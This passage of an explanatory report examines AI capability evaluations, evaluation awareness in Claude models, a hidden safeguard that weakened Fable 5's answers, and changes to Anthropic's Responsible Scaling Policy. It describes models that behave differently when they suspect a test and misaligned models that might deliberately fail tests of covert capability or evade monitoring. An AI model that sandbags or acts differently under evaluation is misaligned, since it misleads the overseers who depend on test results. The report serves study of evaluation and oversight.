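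*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the system card, the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model. Investigators used interpretability tools to look inside Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of transcripts, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The share was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

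As cheema points out, the system card gives almost no estimate of how, or how much, the model's choices changed. A model that suspects a test might take more care, refuse more often or try less hard, and only some of these would make it look less capable. The 43% also comes from audits of conduct, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 underperforms on tests of ability.

Comparing runs with and without suspicion is one way to measure its effect, but this gets harder as suspicion becomes more common. If 96% of runs include it, only about four in every 100 don't. Those four may also differ in other ways, for example because they contain the most realistic tasks.

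### Failures caused by a developer's filter

Outside evaluators usually test a model through the developer's service, which may include filters that block or alter some answers. These filters can lower a score even when the model is able to do the task. If the developer doesn't disclose the filters, evaluators can't tell whether they caused a low score.

This became a practical concern on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5. In a passage Simon Willison (2026) quotes, the original version described a safeguard against using the model to develop competing frontier models. It would make Fable 5 less effective without notifying the user, whereas other safeguards, such as those for biology and cybersecurity, openly hand a request to a less capable model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of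 organizations.

That estimate is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about training frontier models. Someone who tests how well Fable 5 does AI research might trigger the safeguard on a large share of tasks. Suppose a model solves 70% of such tasks without interference, but a hidden filter affects 40% of them and cuts its success rate on those to 20%. The score is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%, the same as for an unfiltered model that solves half the tasks. A positive control would show that the test can detect the ability, but not that the service ran the model without interference.

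Mahran's theory also applies here if the "agent" is the whole service, including the filter. The developer, rather than the model, makes the deliberate choice, but outsiders see the same evidence either way. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* calls the Fable 5 safeguard "deliberately triggered sandbagging". Outsiders can use the most promising remedy from the auditing game only if the developer lets them train the model.

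After strong criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In the 11 June changelog entry of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that an earlier version described the original safeguard.

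Visible filters still distort scores, but evaluators can see where. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to 56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards redirected to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards redirected about 15% of tasks.

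Whether to use the filtered or the unfiltered score depends on the purpose. The filtered score measures what ordinary users can get from the service, and is relevant to misuse as long as attackers can't get around the filter. The unfiltered score matters if someone steals the model, or if the model itself causes harm inside the company that built it. An evaluator who doesn't know that a filter exists can't tell which score they have measured. Forethought therefore argues that developers should take guarantees about how they run a model as seriously as their published statements of how they train it to behave.

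## Anthropic's attempts to rule out dangerous capabilities

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even when nobody can tell if its failures reflect a lack of ability, poor elicitation or sandbagging. Anthropic wrote a rule for this situation into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. Under the version in force when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous unless the company could show otherwise.

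### A policy that required a case for safety

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough. A model would reach one of them, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would reach another if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

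When this version took effect, all of Anthropic's models had AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) safeguards. A model that reached CBRN-3 needed ASL-3 safeguards, which gave stronger protection against misuse and against theft by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups.

To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic's staff had to make an affirmative case that it was far enough below the thresholds. They had to do four things:

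- map the most likely and most serious ways of causing harm, and argue that they had left no substantial risk untested
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that faulty tests had not caused the failures
- try to elicit the skills with the resources of a realistic attacker, on versions of the model without safety training
- forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests.

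If Anthropic could not make this case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It would switch to ASL-3 and test again to confirm that the model didn't need ASL-4. Anthropic anticipated in a footnote to the policy that a model might spend a long time without anyone being able to show that it was close to a threshold or rule this out.

Evaluators can apply such a policy by setting a "yellow line", a test score some way below the level they consider dangerous. If the danger level is 80% and the yellow line is 50%, they treat a score of 40% as ruling out the dangerous capability. A score of 60% doesn't rule it out, but doesn't show that the model has it either. Anthropic used an easier ability in a similar way for its two AI research thresholds. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic considered both thresholds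 ruled out. Otherwise, the model needed testing for the thresholds themselves.

Deciding how far below the danger level to set the line is difficult. Anthropic's original policy set a sixfold buffer, which the company dropped in October 2024. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the exact buffer needed. The same revision replaced tests chosen in advance with the affirmative case, because preset tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. The change let evaluators use their best current tests but made it harder for outsiders to check whether the company had moved the line after seeing the results.

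### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. It said it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, although it had not concluded that the model had done so. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model.

The model's system card describes one of the tests behind the decision, in which small groups of people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. With Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released on the same day, the average was 42%, or 1.7 times the internet-only score.

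Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

The measurement was too imprecise to rule out dangerous capabilities. The averages for the internet and Opus 4 groups each had a margin of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). Both extremes are unlikely, but a true ratio above 2.8 is quite possible. The trial also graded written plans, and carrying out a plan takes laboratory skills that no written test can measure.

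### When a 3% chance of danger justifies precaution

A simple decision rule shows why acting without proof can be reasonable. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *M* the cost of releasing a dangerous model, and *D* the cost of needlessly delaying a harmless one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and delaying it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*. Release is the cheaper choice if

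*p*/(1 − *p*) × *M*/*D* < 1,

that is, if the odds of danger, multiplied by the cost of a missed danger relative to a needless delay, are below one.

Suppose a missed danger would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and experts put the chance of danger at 5% before testing. Multiplying the odds of danger, 1 to 19, by 100 gives 5.3, which is above 1, so the company should wait. It then runs a test whose result is twice as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. This halves the odds and lowers the chance of danger to 2.6%. The product is now 2.6, so the company should still wait, even though it is 97% sure the model is harmless. To justify release, the test result would have to be more than 5.3 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one.

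Anthropic had a third option, which was to release the model with stronger safeguards. Suppose these safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm and cost a tenth as much as a needless delay. With the cost of a needless delay as the unit, the expected costs are:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release as it is | Release with safeguards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
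| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 2.6% | 2.6 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.1 | 0.90 |

With these numbers, safeguards are worth adding once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.1%, and delay is the best choice above about 8%. An inconclusive test usually leaves the chance between those thresholds. The cheaper and more effective the safeguards are, the less evidence of danger a company should need before using them.

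### The cost and selective use of precaution

One objection is that safeguards and delays do harm even when the danger turns out not to exist. Filters can block legitimate science, as Claude Fable 5's lower score on science questions showed. If a company had to act on every danger it could not disprove, it would never release anything.

The decision rule avoids this extreme by requiring a low enough probability of danger instead of proof of safety, but its numbers depend on judgement. If a missed danger is only ten times as bad as a needless delay, the model with a 2.6% chance of danger passes easily, because 0.026 times 10 is 0.26. A company that picks the ratio after seeing the test result can justify either passing the model or delaying it.

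A company can also choose which capabilities its precautions cover. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking, only a promise of continuing assessment, so failing to rule out that ability triggered no specific safeguards. A company can also make precaution less demanding by redefining the safeguards. Version 2.2 took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4 and removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that weapons-related misuse was more likely to come from tricking a model than from stealing it. That may be right, but changing the standard so close to a release shows why outsiders want it fixed before testing.

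### What version 3 changed

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the science of evaluation could not establish whether they had passed them.

Biology was Anthropic's main example. The models passed most of Anthropic's quick, easy tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to argue that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

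When Anthropic could not rule out that a model had dangerous capabilities, it could handle the uncertainty internally by adding safeguards. But it had also hoped that crossing a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and "we can't rule it out" did not persuade them. Anthropic said that one company alone might be unable to meet the stricter requirements planned for later thresholds.

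Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. At higher thresholds, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard on its own. Anthropic also dropped its earlier commitment not to train or deploy a model unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Instead, it promised a public list of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models.

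Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, it would have applied stricter safeguards or restricted the model. Under version 3, in the same situation, it mainly publishes an assessment and works towards goals that it describes as nonbinding.

Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to others because it is costly, and that a report admitting high risk while defending deployment would not get the same reaction. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

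However, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably after studying it. Under the old policy, declaring a threshold crossed could have forced Anthropic to pause or to pay for very expensive safeguards, which gave it a reason not to declare one. The commitment was also weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think it is better for a company to be open about its limits than to maintain promises it won't keep.

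The argument continued into the autumn, when Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, listed the new policy among Anthropic's failures, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). There is some evidence that a company can slow down without a binding promise. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 after a series of incidents with misbehaving models (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). But the companies chose when to slow down, and a promise matters most when a company would rather continue.

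### Low risk because of limited abilities

The first Risk Report, from February 2026, argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

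Something similar happened with the August report, which assessed the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published its assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

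They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

If a developer judges a model safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, that judgment depends on an upper bound on the model's abilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that it is capable of a catastrophic act, and a 50% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. If the three are independent, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the overall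 chance rises to 2.5%. A developer who had relied on the 1% would need much better alignment or monitoring to bring the risk back down.

The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills needed to do harm unnoticed. The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. A misaligned model might deliberately fail the tests that measure them. The argument has to cover misaligned models, but the assumption that a model cooperates with testing is weakest for them.

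In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities from the results. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend in AI progress and limited information from Anthropic. The tests measured software and research skills, so they provide little evidence about covert skills. They do show that evaluators can end up relying on forecasts to set a bound when their tasks are not hard enough.

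In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that this kind of argument will stop working. Developers can rely on a simple case based on limited abilities while the risk is "merely plausible", but should add evidence about monitoring and the model's behaviour as the risk becomes harder to rule out. METR's review suggests that in 2026 this additional evidence was not yet strong enough to support the conclusion on its own.

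### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had crossed a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but it did not say that any existing model had crossed it. One way to cross the threshold is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. This second way also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that progress is likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

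The policy defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' normal progress in one. In its example, improvements in computing power and algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in the same time.

By August, the measurements were very close to the threshold. Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one, and no current measurement could reliably detect the difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found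 it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic's position changed across its filings with the US financial regulator, which companies must make before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, it warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and on how fast its work was advancing overall, not on results from current models. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the direction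 of the company's research.

Because Anthropic based its decision on what it expected, it didn't need to wait for a model to show the ability or argue that its search for the ability was complete. This makes sense when measurements lag behind the research that produced the models, since safeguards may take months to build. If the expectation is wrong, a company does some unnecessary preparation, but waiting too long could leave it without safeguards just when AI is speeding up that research.

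But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. As Zinner points out, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redactions included forecasts for future models.

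Anthropic also revised its definition of the threshold in April and July 2026, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July version excludes cases in which AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic reasoned that the overall trend might then continue without accelerating. These revisions may have improved the definition, but they make it hard to tell whether a declaration reflects a change in the evidence or in the definition.

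The consequences are less demanding than those of the old policy. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, pursue ambitious security research and test its models' alignment more systematically. It doesn't have to pause. It must arrange an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. But the policy defines "highly capable" by whether a model has crossed the same threshold, and it is unclear how that applies when the company has crossed it and its newest released model has not. In the filing, Anthropic says only that it is evaluating the implications. On 2 December, version 3.4 was still at the top of its list of policy versions.

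The old policy's incentive problem may help explain why Anthropic was willing to declare the threshold met on such uncertain evidence. A company has less reason to avoid a declaration that commits it to less, so the warning comes earlier but triggers less protection.

### Other companies' failed rule-outs

In July 2025, OpenAI made a choice much like Anthropic's on Opus 4. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as having high biological and chemical capability and switched on the matching safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which work like yellow lines, below its danger levels, so that a model triggers a closer look and preparations before it becomes dangerous.

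OpenAI went further in August 2026 by pausing parts of the development of its Astra model. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that internal tests had found significant progress in coding and hacking, and that the model had crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's pause over abilities its tests had found is easier to justify than a pause over abilities that tests had failed to rule out.
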